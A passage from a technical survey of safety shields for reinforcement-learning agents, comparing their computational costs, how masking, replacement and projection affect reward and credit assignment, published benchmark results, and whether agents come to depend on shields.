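The program does this once. A shield that samples futures does nothing in advance, but for each proposed action it simulates, say, 185 futures, enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. That takes

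$$185\times20=3{,}700\text{ model steps}$$

per decision, or 3.7 billion over a million decisions. The totals are equal after about 1.4 million decisions, although an update and a model step need not take the same time. The table assumes a computer that performs 100 million updates or one million model steps per second.

| Case | Updates before use | Time before use | Model steps per decision | Time per decision |
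|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.1 billion | 51 seconds | 3,700 | 3.7 milliseconds |
| Seven variables | 102 billion | 17 minutes | 3,700 | 3.7 milliseconds |
| Eight variables | 2 trillion | 5.7 hours | 3,700 | 3.7 milliseconds |
| Horizon of 40 steps | 10.2 billion | 1.7 minutes | 7,400 | 7.4 milliseconds |
| Horizon of 100 steps | 25.6 billion | 4.3 minutes | 18,500 | 18.5 milliseconds |
| Ruling out risks above 0.1% | 5.1 billion | 51 seconds | 60,000 | 60 milliseconds |
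| Ruling out risks above 0.001% | 5.1 billion | 51 seconds | 6 million | 6 seconds |

Each extra variable multiplies the work of the precomputed shield by 20 but doesn't change the number of simulated steps. A longer horizon increases both in proportion. A rarer risk affects only sampling, because the dynamic program calculates a probability of 0.001% as easily as one of 10%. The last two rows assume that the shield finds no violation in any of its simulated futures.

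The precomputed shield responds almost immediately because it only looks up an entry in a table, but the table has to fit into memory. With one bit per action, it takes up 32 megabytes for six variables, 640 megabytes for seven and 12.8 gigabytes for eight. Storing each risk as a 32-bit number, so that a designer can change the threshold later, takes 32 times as much space.

A sampling shield has to finish before the next action is due. An agent that acts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per decision, so a shield could take 60 milliseconds but not 6 seconds. If the model is a neural network, each step can take much longer than the microsecond assumed here. Graphics processors help by simulating many futures at once, but the steps within each future have to run in order, so 20 steps of a millisecond each take at least 20 milliseconds on any number of processors. The Atari shield of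 Goodall and Belardinelli simulates 512 futures of up to 15 steps, or up to 7,680 network steps per decision. Over 10 million interactions, the total is up to about 77 billion network steps.

These figures are for a post-shield. A pre-shield would have to test all four actions, which would raise the count from 3,700 to 14,800 steps. The precomputed table already covers every action.

Simulation takes much less computation in a deterministic environment with a backup policy. With up to 20 steps of recovery, Bastani's shield would simulate at most 21 steps per decision. Without a backup policy, a shield that tried every 20-step sequence, with four possible actions at each step, could have to simulate $4^{20}$ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion.

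The count of 5.1 billion updates does not include building the model. On all three grids in the vehicle experiment of Corsi and colleagues, finding the transitions took longer than solving the games. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found in Particle World that a shield computed in advance can also be slow to use if it has to evaluate numerical rules instead of reading a table.

A better abstraction can save more computing time than a faster computer. Könighofer and colleagues note that a drone's collision shield can ignore features such as temperature and the position of the destination. If an expert can show that one of the six variables in the illustration is irrelevant to safety, dropping it cuts the number of updates from 5.1 billion to 256 million.

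## What shields do to learning and reward

A shield changes the experience an agent learns from. It either removes actions from the agent's options or replaces the action the agent chose. When it replaces an action, the learning algorithm receives a reward that the agent's own choice did not produce. How much reward the agent loses therefore depends on which actions the shield allows, how it changes actions, and how the algorithm records the change.

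### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of dealing with unsafe actions. *Action masking* lets the agent choose only among safe actions, as a pre-shield does. *Action replacement* overrides an unsafe action with a random safe one or with one from a failsafe controller. *Action projection* overrides an unsafe action with the safe action closest to it.

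Suppose an agent steers with a number between −1 and 1, only values from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe, and the agent proposes 0.8. Random replacement picks any value in the safe range, while projection picks 0.5. Masking deletes unsafe actions from a list, but a continuous range has no list, so Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit the safe one. This turns 0.8 into 0.4, but it also changes safe proposals, such as 0.2 to 0.1. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, so if the safe values ran from −0.2 to 0.8, the agent could use only those from −0.2 to 0.2.

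The three methods also affect exploration differently. Random replacement swaps each rejected action for a safe one, with every safe action equally likely. Projection swaps it for one at the edge of the safe range, and Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves few safe actions at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the agent may have almost no safe actions left to choose from.

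### Which action gets the credit

Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose a delivery drone proposes to fly east into a building, and a post-shield sends it north instead. The current estimates are 6 for east and 5 for north. The step earns a reward of −1 and leads to a cell whose best action has an estimated value of 10. With $\gamma=0.9$, the target is $-1+0.9\times10=8$. The table shows the four possible updates for $\alpha=0.5$.

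| What the algorithm records | New estimate for east | New estimate for north | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | $6+0.5(8-6)=7$ | 5 | East |
| The proposed action with a penalty of 5 | $6+0.5(3-6)=4.5$ | 5 | North |
| The executed action | 6 | $5+0.5(8-5)=6.5$ | North |
| Both actions, with the penalty for the proposed one | 4.5 | 6.5 | North |

If the algorithm credits the proposed action with the reward, the estimate for east approaches 8. The estimate is accurate as long as the shield replaces every flight east with a flight north, but it doesn't train the agent to stop proposing east.

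Crediting the executed action gives north its correct value, but the estimate for east never changes because the drone never flies east. If that estimate had started at 9, the agent would keep proposing east.

A penalty removes this problem but is hard to tune. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried different penalties in a navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect, while at 0.1 the agent avoided interventions above all else and performed much worse.

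With a mask, the agent chooses north itself, so the proposed and executed actions are the same. The update still has to ignore blocked actions in the next cell. If the action with a value of 10 is blocked and the best permitted action has a value of 8, the target is $-1+0.9\times8=6.2$, and the estimate for north rises only to 5.6.

### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) steady in a vertical plane despite disturbances. All three methods used the same precomputed set of safe states, so differences in performance came from how they intervened. They trained five algorithms, ten times for each configuration. Three were for continuous actions (TD3, SAC and a version of proximal policy optimization, or PPO), and two were for discrete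 actions (a deep Q-network and another version of PPO).

No shielded agent violated the safety rules in either task. Without a shield, the three algorithms with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96% on the quadrotor, even after training.

The next table shows the reward of three algorithms on the quadrotor after training, when each algorithm credited the proposed action. Values closer to zero are better. The last column gives the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. Masking has no comparable figure because it prevents the algorithm from proposing unsafe actions.

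| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking | Steps changed by replacement and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 | 23% and 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 | 2% and 46% |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 12% and 26% |

Random replacement performed best on average across the five algorithms, but not for every algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable formula for the safe actions. Projection intervened more often, and small numerical errors sometimes left its optimisation program without a solution, so the shield needed a fallback.

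The choice of update strongly affected PPO but had little effect on TD3 and SAC. Each cell below gives the reward on the quadrotor with random replacement, followed by the share of steps in which the shield intervened.

| Algorithm | Proposed action | Proposed action with penalty | Executed action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39, 23% | −0.28, 10% | −0.43, 86% | −0.36, 41% |
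| PPO, discrete | −0.13, 2% | −0.11, 0% | −0.42, 82% | −0.38, 32% |
| TD3 | −0.19, 12% | −0.21, 13% | −0.18, 7% | −0.21, 6% |
| SAC | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.16, 5% |

PPO is an *on-policy* algorithm, meaning it assumes its training data comes from its current policy, but a random replacement may be an action that this policy would almost never choose. TD3 and SAC are *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from actions chosen in any way.

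Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action in a post-shield, which suits off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning but made PPO worse in this benchmark. Krasowski and colleagues recommend a penalty where possible, which gave the best results on average. The right choice may also depend on the task, since penalties did not help in the grid-world experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues.

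The benchmark covers only tasks in which safe behavior mostly also earns high reward. For example, a quadrotor earns the most reward by hovering at its target position, which is far from danger. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks where the fastest route is risky. On the easier pendulum task, most variants performed almost equally well.

### Reducing the number of interventions

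Frequent interventions can be a problem even if they prevent every accident. Sudden braking is uncomfortable for people nearby and strains the hardware, and a stopped robot needs time to start moving again. Thumm and colleagues therefore looked for ways to avoid emergency stops.

In their system, each of the agent's actions lasts several control steps. At every control step, the shield checks whether the robot could still stop safely after one more step, and it stops the robot if not. An action can therefore begin normally and end in an emergency stop. Two additional methods check the whole action before it starts:

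- *Proactive replacement* tries random alternatives until one passes the check.
- *Proactive projection* keeps the robot's intended direction but shortens the movement so that it ends before an obstacle.

If neither finds a suitable action, the robot takes a neutral one, such as not moving, and the shield keeps checking every control step.

The first tests used four navigation tasks in Safety Gym, with ten training runs each. Projection greatly reduced emergency stops in all four and lowered reward only slightly. Replacement helped less because random sampling often found no action that passed. The shield prevented all collisions, but it had access to the exact positions of obstacles, which the agent did not.

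In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the ordinary shield intervened in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Replacement and projection both lowered the rate to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce the reward, and projection reduced it only a little. A third approach, which trained the agent to keep interventions below a set limit, failed to learn a good policy for this task.

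These figures count only emergency stops. Proactive replacement and projection also override the agent, so fewer emergency stops do not show that the agent learned to propose safer actions.

### Why shields can speed up or slow down learning

A shield can speed up learning by preventing failures that end episodes early. Suppose a goal is 20 steps away and an untrained drone has a 10% chance of crashing at each step. Only $0.9^{20}\approx12\%$ of episodes then last long enough to reach the goal. With a shield that prevents crashes, every episode does, so the drone has far more opportunities to find the goal and learn from its reward.

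The two-drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues showed a similar speedup. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each safety violation and a small penalty for every step. The unshielded agent caught up with the shielded one within about 120,000 training steps, so the shield saved training time rather than improving the final policy. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* explains that the shield helped in its own experiment with a patrolling opponent because it handled avoiding the opponent, so the agent could concentrate on the task instead of learning to dodge by trial and error.

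Shields can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise to new situations. A drone that has never flown close to a building has no experience of the wind there, and a restrictive shield may keep it from discovering a better route. In one of its environments, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* left its latent shield off at the start of training and introduced it later, which allows more exploration but also more early accidents.

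### Whether agents come to depend on a shield

An agent can become dependent on its shield, as the Q-learning example shows. If the algorithm credits the proposed action, the agent learns that flying east is worth about 8, because the shield has always sent it north instead. Without the shield, the same policy may fly the drone into the building. A mask can cause a similar problem, because the agent never tries the blocked actions, so its estimates of their values may be wrong.

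*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to play Snake with and without a shield, using a reward that encouraged them to cut off their opponent. In one version, the shielded agent also received a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. Each finished policy then played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield performed better than all the others, including those that had received penalties. The paper suggests that the shield blocks an action well before the collision it might cause, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what the actual danger is.

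Carr and colleagues also warn against switching a shield off suddenly, because the agent will have come to rely on it too heavily. They propose phasing the shield out by applying it with a probability that falls over time. The agent then receives negative rewards for some unsafe actions while the shield still blocks others, which encourages it not to rely on the shield. The method allows accidents, so it is suitable only for training in a simulator or for rules whose violation would do little harm.

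Adding a shield only after training can also reduce performance. In their 2023 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues compared agents trained with a shield, agents given one after training, and unshielded agents with penalties of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for violations. Higher penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it. A shield added after training did guarantee safety, but its interventions could reduce performance more than those of a shield used during training, because the agent had learned a strategy that conflicted with the shield.

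A shield added only after training can still be much better than none. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that leads a person around obstacles. In simulation with perfect sensors, using the shield only during testing raised the share of collision-free episodes from 32% to 92%. With noisy sensors, training with a mild version of the shield worked better than adding it only for testing, because the robot could adapt its navigation to the interventions.

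### The missing comparison between the two families

None of the published experiments discussed so far trains the same agent on the same task with a specification-based shield and then with a model-based one, though such a comparison may exist. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* comes closest. It compares latent shielding, which sampled 20 futures at each step, with bounded prescience shielding, which sampled 1,024, but both methods simulate actions at run time.

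Results from separate papers cannot fill this gap. In the game Seaquest, for example, Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield from written rules, and their agent scored about the same with and without it. Goodall and Belardinelli simulated actions in a world model, and their agent's best score was about 30 times higher with the shield. The two experiments used different learning algorithms and different rules, and the second result is the best score from a single training run, so the difference does not show that shields based on simulation reduce reward less.

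There is therefore no direct evidence that one family of shields generally reduces reward less than the other. A fair test of two shields would use the same safety rules, risk limit, learning algorithm, and methods of replacing actions and assigning credit. Credit assignment matters because, in the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, changing only the update lowered discrete PPO's reward from −0.11 to −0.42. A difference of that size between two shields could therefore come entirely from the training code.
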